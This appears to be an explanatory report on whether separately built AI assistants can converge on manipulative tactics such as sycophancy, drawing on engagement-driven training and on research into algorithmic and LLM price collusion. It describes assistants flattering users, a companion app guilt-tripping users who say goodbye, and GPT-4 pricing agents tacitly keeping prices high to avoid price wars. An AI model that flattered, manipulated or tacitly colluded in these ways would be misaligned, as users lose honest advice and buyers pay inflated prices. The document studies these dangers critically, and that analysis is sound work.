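# Can separately developed AI assistants converge on the same persuasion tactics without communicating?

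## The question and three ways assistants can come to act alike

An AI assistant is a conversational product built on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI are assistants, as are companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which people use more for company than for work. Different firms develop these products, and many of the firms gain when people keep coming back. Every assistant also influences its users through what it praises, recommends or warns against. The question is whether separately developed assistants could settle on the same ways of influencing people with no contact between the assistants or their makers. It concerns economics and competition law as much as computer science.

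Suppose a user leaves an AI assistant because it called her business plan brilliant and gave way whenever she pushed back. She pastes the same plan into two other companies' assistants and gets much the same praise. Researchers call this habit sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines broadly as AI systems agreeing with users "even when that agreement is not warranted". She cannot tell from the replies why the three assistants act alike. People disagree about the cause even for a single product. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users blame training on human ratings, some the training text, some a business decision to hold attention, and some the users themselves.

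### How companies make an assistant

The developer begins with pretraining, which means running trillions of words and word fragments, mostly from the internet, through a model and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. The pretrained model can imitate almost any kind of writer, including flatterers and swindlers, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training steps that follow pretraining. The company first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. The signals cover whether an answer is correct,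 helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

People are too slow to rate millions of answers, so a second model, the reward model, usually does most of the scoring. Developers often train it on pairs of answers in which a human rater has picked the better one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version, used for Meta's social chat characters. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits these numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Developers then train the chat model to give answers with a higher r, so it learns whatever raters tend to prefer, for good reasons or bad.

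Engagement optimization means training or tuning a system to increase use, such as session length, return visits or approval ratings. The most direct way to do this is through the reward. Nobody can calculate how a small change to a model's internal numbers will change next week's usage, so Nie and colleagues built proxy measures. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings supplied the main reward. Smaller models learned from live traffic to predict what a user would do after a given reply. The team selected replies for training the next version using two of these predictions, whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days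 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

Engagement can also shape an assistant after training, when a company chooses which version to release. Companies commonly run A/B tests, which show candidate versions to random groups of users and compare the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the April candidate stood out in such a test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A company that kept every engagement signal out of its training rewards could still end up with a more flattering assistant if it released whichever candidate brought people back.

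Chai Research, which runs a chatbot platform, found a way to shape its chatbots' replies without changing the underlying model. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signals from user interactions and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies before the user saw them.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That signal is ambiguous, because both good advice and flattery bring people back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe an internal memo from October 2025 that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

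### Persuasion, manipulation and correlated influence

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. A persuasion tactic is a recurring way of doing this, such as flattery, guilt or many factual claims packed closely together. Rational persuasion offers evidence and reasons, and succeeds only if these hold up when the person examines them. Manipulation deceives people or exploits a weakness instead of giving them reasons.

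Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The definition above is close to one Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses alongside competing definitions. An influential alternative defines manipulation as hidden influence, but people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, nonetheless think some covertness is probably necessary, because a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, not manipulated. The disagreement affects how to classify, for example, a companion app that answers every goodbye with a complaint of loneliness. The app hides very little but plays on guilt, so Rudinow's definition covers it, while a covertness test might not.

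Flattery can give someone with a good plan a reason for confidence, but it deceives her about the plan's quality if the assistant would have praised any plan.

Many definitions of manipulation written for humans also require intent, which is hard to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour its designers never intended, either by imitating manipulative text or because the behaviour raises approval, clicks or watch time. It is easier to ask how an influence works on the user than what a model or a large company intended by it.

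Correlated influence is influence by different assistants that pushes their users in the same direction, so that it adds up instead of cancelling. Suppose ten assistants with equal numbers of users each shift opinion on some issue by a random amount, as likely up as down, with a standard deviation of one point. If the shifts are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.32 points, because they partly cancel. If every pair of assistants has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 0.74, and adding more assistants with the same correlation can't bring it below about 0.71. Having ten companies in the market then protects the public much less than it seems to. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) examines correlations between models' effects on opinion, though in simulated groups, not among real people.

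Assistants can share a tactic without pushing opinion in one direction. Three assistants that agree with everybody will tell both a socialist and a libertarian that they are right, which does not bring the two closer together. Their combined effect could be to make users more confident in views they already hold, or to strengthen their habit of returning. But three assistants that all supply facts for the same side of a question would move both users the same way.

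### Three routes to the same behaviour

Drivers sometimes notice that the petrol stations in their area have raised prices by the same amount at the same time. The FTC, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, says this could be price fixing or independent responses to the same market conditions. Even without a secret meeting, two stations could come to match prices in quite different ways.

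Perhaps both managers learned from the same handbook to add five cents on holiday weekends. This route is shared origins, where assistants resemble each other because their data, methods or suppliers overlap. Much of their pretraining text comes from the same internet. The "ideal responses" used in fine-tuning may come from existing models, and if one of those belongs to another company, the new assistant can pick up its habits. Some products have run on another company's model, as Replika did with OpenAI's in 2020.

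Two petrol stations may also raise their prices on the same morning because wholesale petrol became more expensive overnight and each manager independently passed the cost on. Shared incentives can make assistants alike in the same way, with each model separately finding the tactic that works best on the same kind of people. If most users rate praise highly, three companies that measure ratings separately can all end up with assistants that praise users. They need no common data, and a company with no competitors could make the same discovery. The routes can also combine, as when a model picks up flattery from its training text and keeps it because users rate it highly.

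Mutual adjustment requires more, because each system's conduct has to depend on how it expects rivals to react. Suppose the two managers can read each other's signs from across the road. Ordinary competition leaves each station with $4,000 a week, and matching high prices would bring each $10,000. A station that undercuts takes $18,000 in the first week, but then its rival cuts too and both fall back to $4,000. Undercutting therefore gains $8,000 once and loses $6,000 in every week that the price war lasts. If a manager expects the war to last two weeks or more, it makes sense to keep the high price, so both stations can keep prices high without the managers ever speaking to each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this kind of reward and punishment as a classic explanation for tacit collusion, with roots in papers by Stigler in 1964 and Friedman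 in 1971.

Only mutual adjustment can produce tacit collusion in the economist's sense, in which rivals, without agreeing or communicating, sustain an outcome better for them than competition. (Courts have their own test for what counts as an agreement.) Some papers use the term more loosely. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) applies it to shopping platforms and sellers that independently learn to exploit the same biases in AI shopping agents. In Affonso's account, the parties do not observe each other's strategies and each gains from exploitation whatever the other does, so this is a case of shared incentives. If firms could no longer observe their rivals, flattery that is profitable on its own would continue, whereas a high price that depends on fear of retaliation would tend to fall.

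### From prices to persuasion

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) starts with the traditional picture of collusion, in which two merchants meet in a tavern and plan to raise prices together. US law has long banned such planning. Sellers increasingly use learning algorithms that adjust prices as market data come in, and economists wanted to know whether these algorithms could also drive up prices without an agreement.

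Prices suited the inquiry well because a price is a single number that rivals can usually see. Once researchers have specified costs and demand, they can also compute a competitive benchmark called a Nash equilibrium, the outcome when each firm does what is best for itself in one round, given what the others do. In the petrol example, the benchmark is the $4,000 week, and profits that stay well above it need an explanation.

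To apply this reasoning to persuasion, researchers would have to replace the price, the benchmark and the assumption that rivals can see each other's moves. A measure such as the share of bad plans that an assistant praises might replace the price, but the answer could depend on which measure they choose. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* notes that earlier work has counted different things as sycophancy, including agreeing with factual errors, endorsing a user's conduct in a personal conflict and supporting a user's existing political views. Two assistants could match on one of these and differ on the rest. An assistant may also treat users differently, flattering one and correcting another, whereas a petrol station posts the same price for every driver.

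The benchmark is harder still to define, because it would have to specify how much each company would flatter if it did the best for itself given the others' choices. That depends on how many users leave because of flattery and how many stay for it. It is also unclear whether collusion would mean more flattery or less. Colluding sellers withhold something their customers want, namely a lower price. If users want candour, the equivalent is that every company keeps flattering and none switches to candour. But if users reward flattery, competition will supply it, and collusion would mean a tacit understanding to flatter less.

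*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models competition of this sort as a game in which AI providers try to steer users toward actions the providers prefer. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines what its model will write next given the conversation so far. Users then choose whom to consult, how to converse and how to act. The conversation rule plays the role that price does in the older models, though it is far more complex than a single number. In one version of the game, providers can set a separate rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules that apply to her.

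Real companies face a similar limit on what they can observe. Any of them can see some of a rival's tactics by opening an account and talking to its assistant. But staff see only their own conversations, not the ones that memory and personalization shape for other people. They also can't see the rival's reward weights or how many return visits a tactic earns. Companies are slow to respond, too. A station can change its posted price in minutes, whereas OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, and the threat of a response months away is a weak deterrent. Pricing programs can take a rival's last price as an input, but in the training methods described above, the model receives no information about rivals. Mutual adjustment between assistants would therefore probably happen through the people who decide what to reward and release.

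No known study tests the whole question directly by letting separately developed assistants compete for the same people and adapt to one another, then checking whether they converge on the same tactics. Affonso's simulation comes closest, but its targets are shopping agents, not people. The evidence has to come from research done for other purposes, including comparisons of what separately trained models write, experiments on how training for approval changes a model, and work on pricing, which covers how rivals react to each other.

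## How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without communicating

The best-known evidence that software can settle on high prices by itself comes from a simulated market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of simple learning programs compete on price. The programs started with no information about the market, could not exchange messages and were not instructed to cooperate, yet almost all of them ended up charging well above the competitive price. Economists still disagree about why. The disagreement matters for AI assistants because some explanations require each seller to observe and respond to its rival, while others do not.

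### How Q-learning works

The programs used Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or state, it can be in and a column for every action it can take. The number in each cell, the Q-value, estimates the total profit if the program takes that action in that state and chooses the best action from then on. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later profit in this total. With δ = 0.95, a profit of 1 next period counts as 0.95 today.

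In the main experiment, each seller chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period, so there were 225 states and each program's table had 3,375 cells. The reward was the seller's profit for the period. Each program received its own profit and its rival's last price, but never the demand formula or anything from the rival's table.

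In each period the program finds the row for the last pair of prices, s, and usually charges the price a with the highest Q-value in that row. It then observes its profit π and the new pair of prices s′, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, ·)]

The bracket adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of the best cell in the next row. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward that sum. Suppose the cell holds 6.00, the profit is 0.34, the best cell in the next row holds 6.20, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The bracket is then 6.23, and the cell rises from 6.00 to about 6.03. The other 3,374 cells keep their old values, even if they are out of date.

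Each program also has to explore, because if it always charged the price that looked best, it would never test the others. It explores by picking one of the 15 prices at random with probability ε. Calvano and colleagues started ε at 1 and let it shrink as e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β sets how fast ε shrinks. In their main experiment, the programs still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% after a million.

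Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single program in a stable environment, under certain conditions. No such guarantee exists for two programs that learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the conditions the other is learning about. The only way to find out what they would do was therefore to run them together in a market.

### The market and the collusion index

Buyers in this market choose between the two sellers' products and buying nothing. The share who buy from seller 1 follows a standard formula called logit demand:

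q₁ = e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + e^((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the quality of each product, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and a₀ is the value of buying nothing. The parameter μ measures how different the two products are to buyers. When μ is close to zero, the products are nearly interchangeable, and a slightly cheaper seller takes almost every sale. Each seller's profit is (price − cost) × share. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which later reused this market with language models as the sellers, lists the original settings: quality 2, cost 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25.

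| Situation | Seller's price | Seller's profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (each seller does its best against the other's price) | 1.473 | 0.2229 |
| Joint monopoly (prices that maximize combined profit) | 1.925 | 0.3375 |
| Best one-period undercut while the rival charges 1.925 | 1.662 | 0.4117 |

The undercut seller earns only about 0.20, which is less than it would make under competition.

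Calvano and colleagues summarized each outcome with a collusion index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π is the average profit per seller once learning has finished, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Competition gives 0 and full monopoly gives 1. A Δ of 0.85 in this market means that each seller earns about 0.32 per period. The index needs exact figures for costs and demand, which a simulation supplies and a real market usually doesn't.

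### When a high price can hold

A seller facing a rival at 1.925 can gain 0.0742 this period by undercutting. The simplest threat that could deter undercutting is what economists call a grim trigger, in which both sellers charge the monopoly price until one undercuts, and then charge the competitive price forever.

Write π_C for the profit from keeping to the high price and π_D for the profit in the period of undercutting. A seller that never undercuts earns π_C every period, worth π_C/(1 − δ) in total. One that undercuts earns π_D once and π_N from then on, worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

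δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting. In this market the condition is δ ≥ 0.0742/0.1888, or about 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give. For the two petrol managers described earlier, the threshold would be 8,000/14,000, or about 0.57. Sellers who adjust prices many times a day should easily meet either threshold, since the next period is only hours or minutes away.

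When the condition holds, a high price can last, but sellers won't necessarily reach it. Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium at any δ, and so are many prices in between. Two human sellers who wanted the high price would have to find it and trust each other to keep to it, which is why economists long thought collusion was difficult without communication.

### What the programs learned

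Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 markets for each. They stopped a market when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Δ was between 70% and 90% across the whole range, and 85% in the combination they studied most closely. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of those markets. In the rest, they charged different prices or repeated a cycle of prices.

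The researchers used a forced-deviation test to check whether anything like a threat was keeping prices high, since high profits alone do not show this. After two programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to undercut the other by the most profitable amount for a single period, then let both set prices as they had learned to. The rival cut its price in the next period, the program that had undercut also kept its price low, and the two prices climbed back together. In most cases, prices had recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut lost more profit than it gained.

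When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival's next price was about 1.54 whether the forced cut had been large or small. After a small cut, both programs priced below the forced price before raising their prices again. Calvano and colleagues think this counts against the idea that prices simply drift back to a resting point after any disturbance, because drifting back would not first move them further away.

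Economists call this pattern "punishment," which can mislead because nothing in the program represents a rival or a wish to harm one. After a price cut, the two sellers are in a different row of the table, where a low price has the highest Q-value.

Two further experiments support the idea that the reaction to price cuts matters. As the researchers made the programs give less weight to future losses, Δ fell smoothly, reaching 16% at δ = 0.35. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, profits were only modestly above the competitive level. A Δ of about 12% could arise merely because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 on offer. If the programs were just bad at finding profitable price cuts, they should have missed them in these markets too.

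The result held in several harder markets. Δ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, and unequal costs lowered it only a little. But when the researchers matched programs that had learned in different pairs, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, because each program had learned a strategy suited to its original rival. The new pairs recovered most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

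The original algorithms needed around 1.5 million rounds to learn, according to Luo, Schoepflin and Wang's *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which is about 14 years at one price change every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation beforehand, but the program would then face rivals it had never trained with. Luo and colleagues studied that situation by letting sellers choose among pretrained programs and ways of updating them. Some stable combinations of these choices still produced collusion, though it weakened among the Q-learners when the sellers had less time together, and unequal costs reduced it substantially. It is also unclear whether real sellers use Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that it is particularly widespread in pricing.

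### Punishment or too little exploration?

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction that Calvano and colleagues drew in later work. Collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and spurious if the programs have merely failed to discover that they could profit by undercutting it.

A seller with no memory, which tracks only the profit each price brings in one period, shows how spurious collusion could arise. Suppose it tries 1.662 while its rival is charging the competitive price, and it records a profit of about 0.195 in its table. Later both sellers move to 1.925, and each earns 0.3375. Cutting its price to 1.662 would now earn the seller 0.4117, but its table still lists 0.195, because Q-learning updates the entry for a price only when the seller charges that price. If random exploration has nearly stopped by then, the entry is never corrected.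 Both sellers keep charging the high price, although either could profitably undercut the other without provoking a response.

If that is what happens, prices should fall when the programs explore more or keep more accurate estimates of what each price earns. Several results fit this prediction. Online Optimization Algorithms also cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a formal proof that collusion disappears if the programs update all their Q-values together, including those for prices they did not charge. Learning to Charge More proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of standard Q-learners ending at high prices is at least some calculable amount, and that they stay there once they stop experimenting. Memoryless programs colluded little in Calvano and colleagues' main market,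 but *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that they can reach high prices in other settings.

Critics have also challenged the forced-deviation test. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also break out after one program raises its price, even though a cartel has no reason to punish a member for charging more. They also found programs that settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them. They acknowledge that such behaviour can still be an equilibrium, but it looks more like a general reaction to unfamiliar prices than a scheme for protecting profits. In separate theoretical work, Lambin argues that prices rise because the programs learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishment is spurious.

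Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) and got the same price war and recovery. They then froze the programs' strategies and tested them further. They argue that the punishment deters only a kind of price cut that no profit-maximizing seller would choose, and that high prices last because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable.

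Calvano and colleagues partly answered this. They calculated each program's best possible reply to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the markets, both programs were already using that reply, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not using it. That loss should have been larger if the programs had been missing large gains from undercutting. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also replied to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had traced high prices to the design of the algorithm. They argued that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

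The finding of high prices is solid, since the critics reproduce it, but a price war after a forced cut is not enough to show what keeps prices high. That probably also requires checking whether other deviations would have been profitable. The cause matters beyond pricing because genuine collusion requires sellers to see and respond to each other's moves, which AI companies can do only partly and slowly. Sellers relying on out-of-date estimates can keep prices high without doing either. Similarly, an AI company that tested a franker assistant once and lost users to more flattering rivals could fail to try again even after those rivals had changed. No study has looked for this.

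Sellers can reach high prices even by ignoring their rivals. Many firms estimate how sales respond to their own price, charge the price that looks best, and repeat. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that this routine can push prices up without sellers punishing each other. If two sellers' prices tend to move together, each loses few customers when it raises its price, because the rival's price has risen too. Each then concludes that its customers don't mind paying more. The paper also finds that prices start to move together even when the sellers experiment independently.

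### High prices without threats

In all the cases of spurious collusion above, a seller is making a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can be high in a competitive market without either a mistake or a threat. Economists had generally assumed that one or the other was necessary.

The simplest example is a market with two sellers who have no costs. Buyers will pay up to 1, and the seller with the lower price makes the whole sale, so competition should push the price almost to zero. One seller first installs a no-regret algorithm. Over a long run, such an algorithm earns on average nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. This is a reasonable way to set prices, and if both sellers use common algorithms of this type, the price falls to the competitive level.

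The second seller, however, can treat the first one's algorithm as fixed and look for the most profitable response. One good response is to ignore what the first seller does and draw a price at random each round from a fixed distribution. For example, it might charge the full price of 1 in 37% of rounds and vary its price in the others, so that overall its price is above 0.75 in 49% of rounds and above 0.5 in 74%. The first seller would then win 74% of the time by charging 0.5, 49% by charging 0.75, or 37% by charging just under 1. Each option earns it about 0.37 per round.

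Since the first seller gains nothing by lowering its price, a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the highest price its best choice, and the no-regret algorithm learns to charge it. The second seller then wins every round in which it draws a lower price, which also earns it about 0.37 per round on average. Together the sellers take about 0.74 per round, so buyers pay roughly 74% of the monopoly price. This matches the 2/e that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically, though the fractions they proved for their general results are smaller.

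The second seller makes no threats, because its prices don't depend on what the first seller does. If the first seller uses a slightly stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller could earn more by switching to any other algorithm on its own. Prices stay high largely because the first seller installs a program and leaves it running, which lets the second plan around it.

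A rule against threats in pricing software would not catch this arrangement, but the arrangement has limits. The first seller's algorithm has to see its rival's prices to work out what other prices would have earned, and AI companies largely lack such a view of their rivals. The result also covers only two sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies larger markets in which the sellers' strategies keep prices high. If one seller earning no more than the typical profit switches to a no-regret strategy, the average price is at most (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, where N is the number of sellers. With ten sellers, that is about a third. However, the price may stay high if the remaining programs can detect the switch and adapt to it.

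### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens to real customers. The main evidence that it may happen is from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations. These stations have to report every price change to a public database in real time, so researchers and competing stations can follow prices closely. Software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017.

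No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team looked for abrupt changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

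Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy the software when its local market is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. Headquarters can subsidize the software, and its decision is less likely to reflect conditions at one station. The method works only if that decision affects a station's margin solely through the software. If so, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

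The differences between local markets are more informative than the average. Stations with no local competitor did not gain significantly, although better demand forecasting should have helped them too. An earlier version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), reports that in areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both adopted, but did not change when only one did. The published version reports an increase of almost 40% in areas with two or three stations when all of them adopted.

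The rise did not begin until about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, which would fit programs that needed time to learn. Stations in these areas also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but they did not follow price increases any faster. A seller would respond this way to make undercutting pointless, but ordinary price matching would produce the same pattern, and Shell had introduced a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015.

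The estimates depend on a guess about which stations had the software, and that guess changed between versions of the paper. The 2021 version used three markers, classed about 30% of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9%. The researchers also could not see which software a station used. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier's product, from a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Two stations using it might have raised prices because they shared a program, or because the supplier's software drew on data from both, rather than because separate programs learned to accommodate each other. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

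*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses better data, from Sweden, that show which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful of stations used AI in 2021–2023, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This does not necessarily contradict the German result. With so few AI stations, there can't have been many places where every competitor used AI, and in Germany a station gained nothing from adopting AI if its competitors didn't.

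## What happens when the pricing agents are different language models

Language models do not need the 1.5 million rounds of practice that the Q-learning programs did. A seller can paste recent sales figures into a prompt and get a price within minutes. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Experiments with language models are also more relevant to the question about assistants, because the sellers run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT or Claude.

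### One model on both sides of the market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Neither copy had the demand formula, a way to send messages or any hint that its competitor was also a program.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the researchers had to supply one. In every round, the prompt contained the seller's cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, the seller's own sales and profits, and the model's notes from the previous round. The model then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price.

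The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. In one, which we'll call the profit prompt, they repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. In the other, the volume prompt, they encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

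Prices ended above the competitive level of 1.47 with both prompts. With the volume prompt, they averaged 1.69, with a Δ of about 0.55. With the profit prompt, the sellers' combined profit came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes went above the monopoly price. Models with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so missing information does not explain the difference. A shop owner could write either prompt in good faith, and if the owner asked ChatGPT whether the prompt would lead the sellers to collude, as the researchers did, it would answer no.

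Fish and colleagues think the models keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences from the models' notes, 239 mentioned price wars, nearly all of them about avoiding one. About 60% of those came from the profit prompt. The notes might not affect the price a model chooses. To test this, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked the model for its price again. The new price was substantially higher. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038, or about 5% of the monopoly markup.

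The notes therefore affect prices, but fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned a price war, so this concern probably doesn't explain most of the increase. The sellers' reactions to each other were also mild. After a rival had charged ten cents less, a seller's price was only about one cent lower with the profit prompt and about a fifth of a cent lower with the volume prompt. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, cut their prices sharply after a forced undercut. But the GPT-4 figures come from ordinary play, and a large forced cut might have provoked a stronger reaction.

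In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, and Δ was about 0.43 on average and 0.60 in the median run. This much more capable model still priced well above the competitive level, though less profitably than GPT-4 had.

### Different goals, information and methods

Two copies of one model might settle on the same high price more easily than two different models would. Fish and colleagues paired a seller using the profit prompt with one using the volume prompt, and both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the volume prompt charged less and earned more.

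Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tried larger differences. Most of their agents ran on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They ran each market ten times, stopping each run after 1,000 rounds or once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

| Market | Price | Rise over 1.47 | Approximate Δ |
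|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
| One agent without its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | never settled |
| Patient agent and Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | never settled |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 1.0 |
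| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 0.6 |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | never settled |

The Δ values come from applying the logit formula to the average prices, assuming every seller charges the average. Where prices never settled, the table shows the lowest price in the final round. A price 10% above the competitive price still gives the sellers about half of the extra profit that a monopoly would, so the percentages can make the remaining collusion look smaller than it is.

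Keppo and colleagues varied the agents' patience by writing a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (short-sighted) into the prompt. Two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. When only one was short-sighted, it slightly undercut the patient agent, which settled on a lower price than it did with a patient rival.

Prices fell further when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. The grim trigger condition described earlier helps to explain this. If a rival detects an undercut only with probability ρ, keeping to the high price pays when

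δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / [(π_D − π_C) + ρ(π_C − π_N)]

When ρ = 1, this reduces to the earlier condition, and the threshold in the two-seller market is 0.39. The threshold rises to 0.56 if the rival detects half of all undercuts and to 0.87 if it detects one in ten. In one typical run, the agent without price data stayed at 1.60 while the other settled just below it, at 1.55. Because AI companies have a limited view of one another, they should likewise find it harder to sustain a shared tactic through threats.

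The runs against Q-learners are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues argue that prices stayed low because a Q-learner cannot detect the cooperative signals in a language model's prices. But the Q-learners had trained with other Q-learners, and Calvano and colleagues found that even two Q-learners mostly stop colluding when paired with rivals they did not train with. Prices could therefore have stayed low because the rival was unfamiliar rather than because it was a different kind of algorithm.

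Adding sellers weakens collusion less than the published percentages suggest, because Keppo and colleagues measured every market against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls with more sellers, to about 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the agents' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% too high. Three agents reached exactly the three-seller monopoly price of 2.00, though they may have chosen it because it is a round number. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but even the lowest of the five final prices was well above the competitive price.

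The two models of different sizes kept prices almost as high as two identical models did, but took more than twice as long to settle. Both were DeepSeek-R1 models built on the same Qwen family, so they differed more in capability than in origin.

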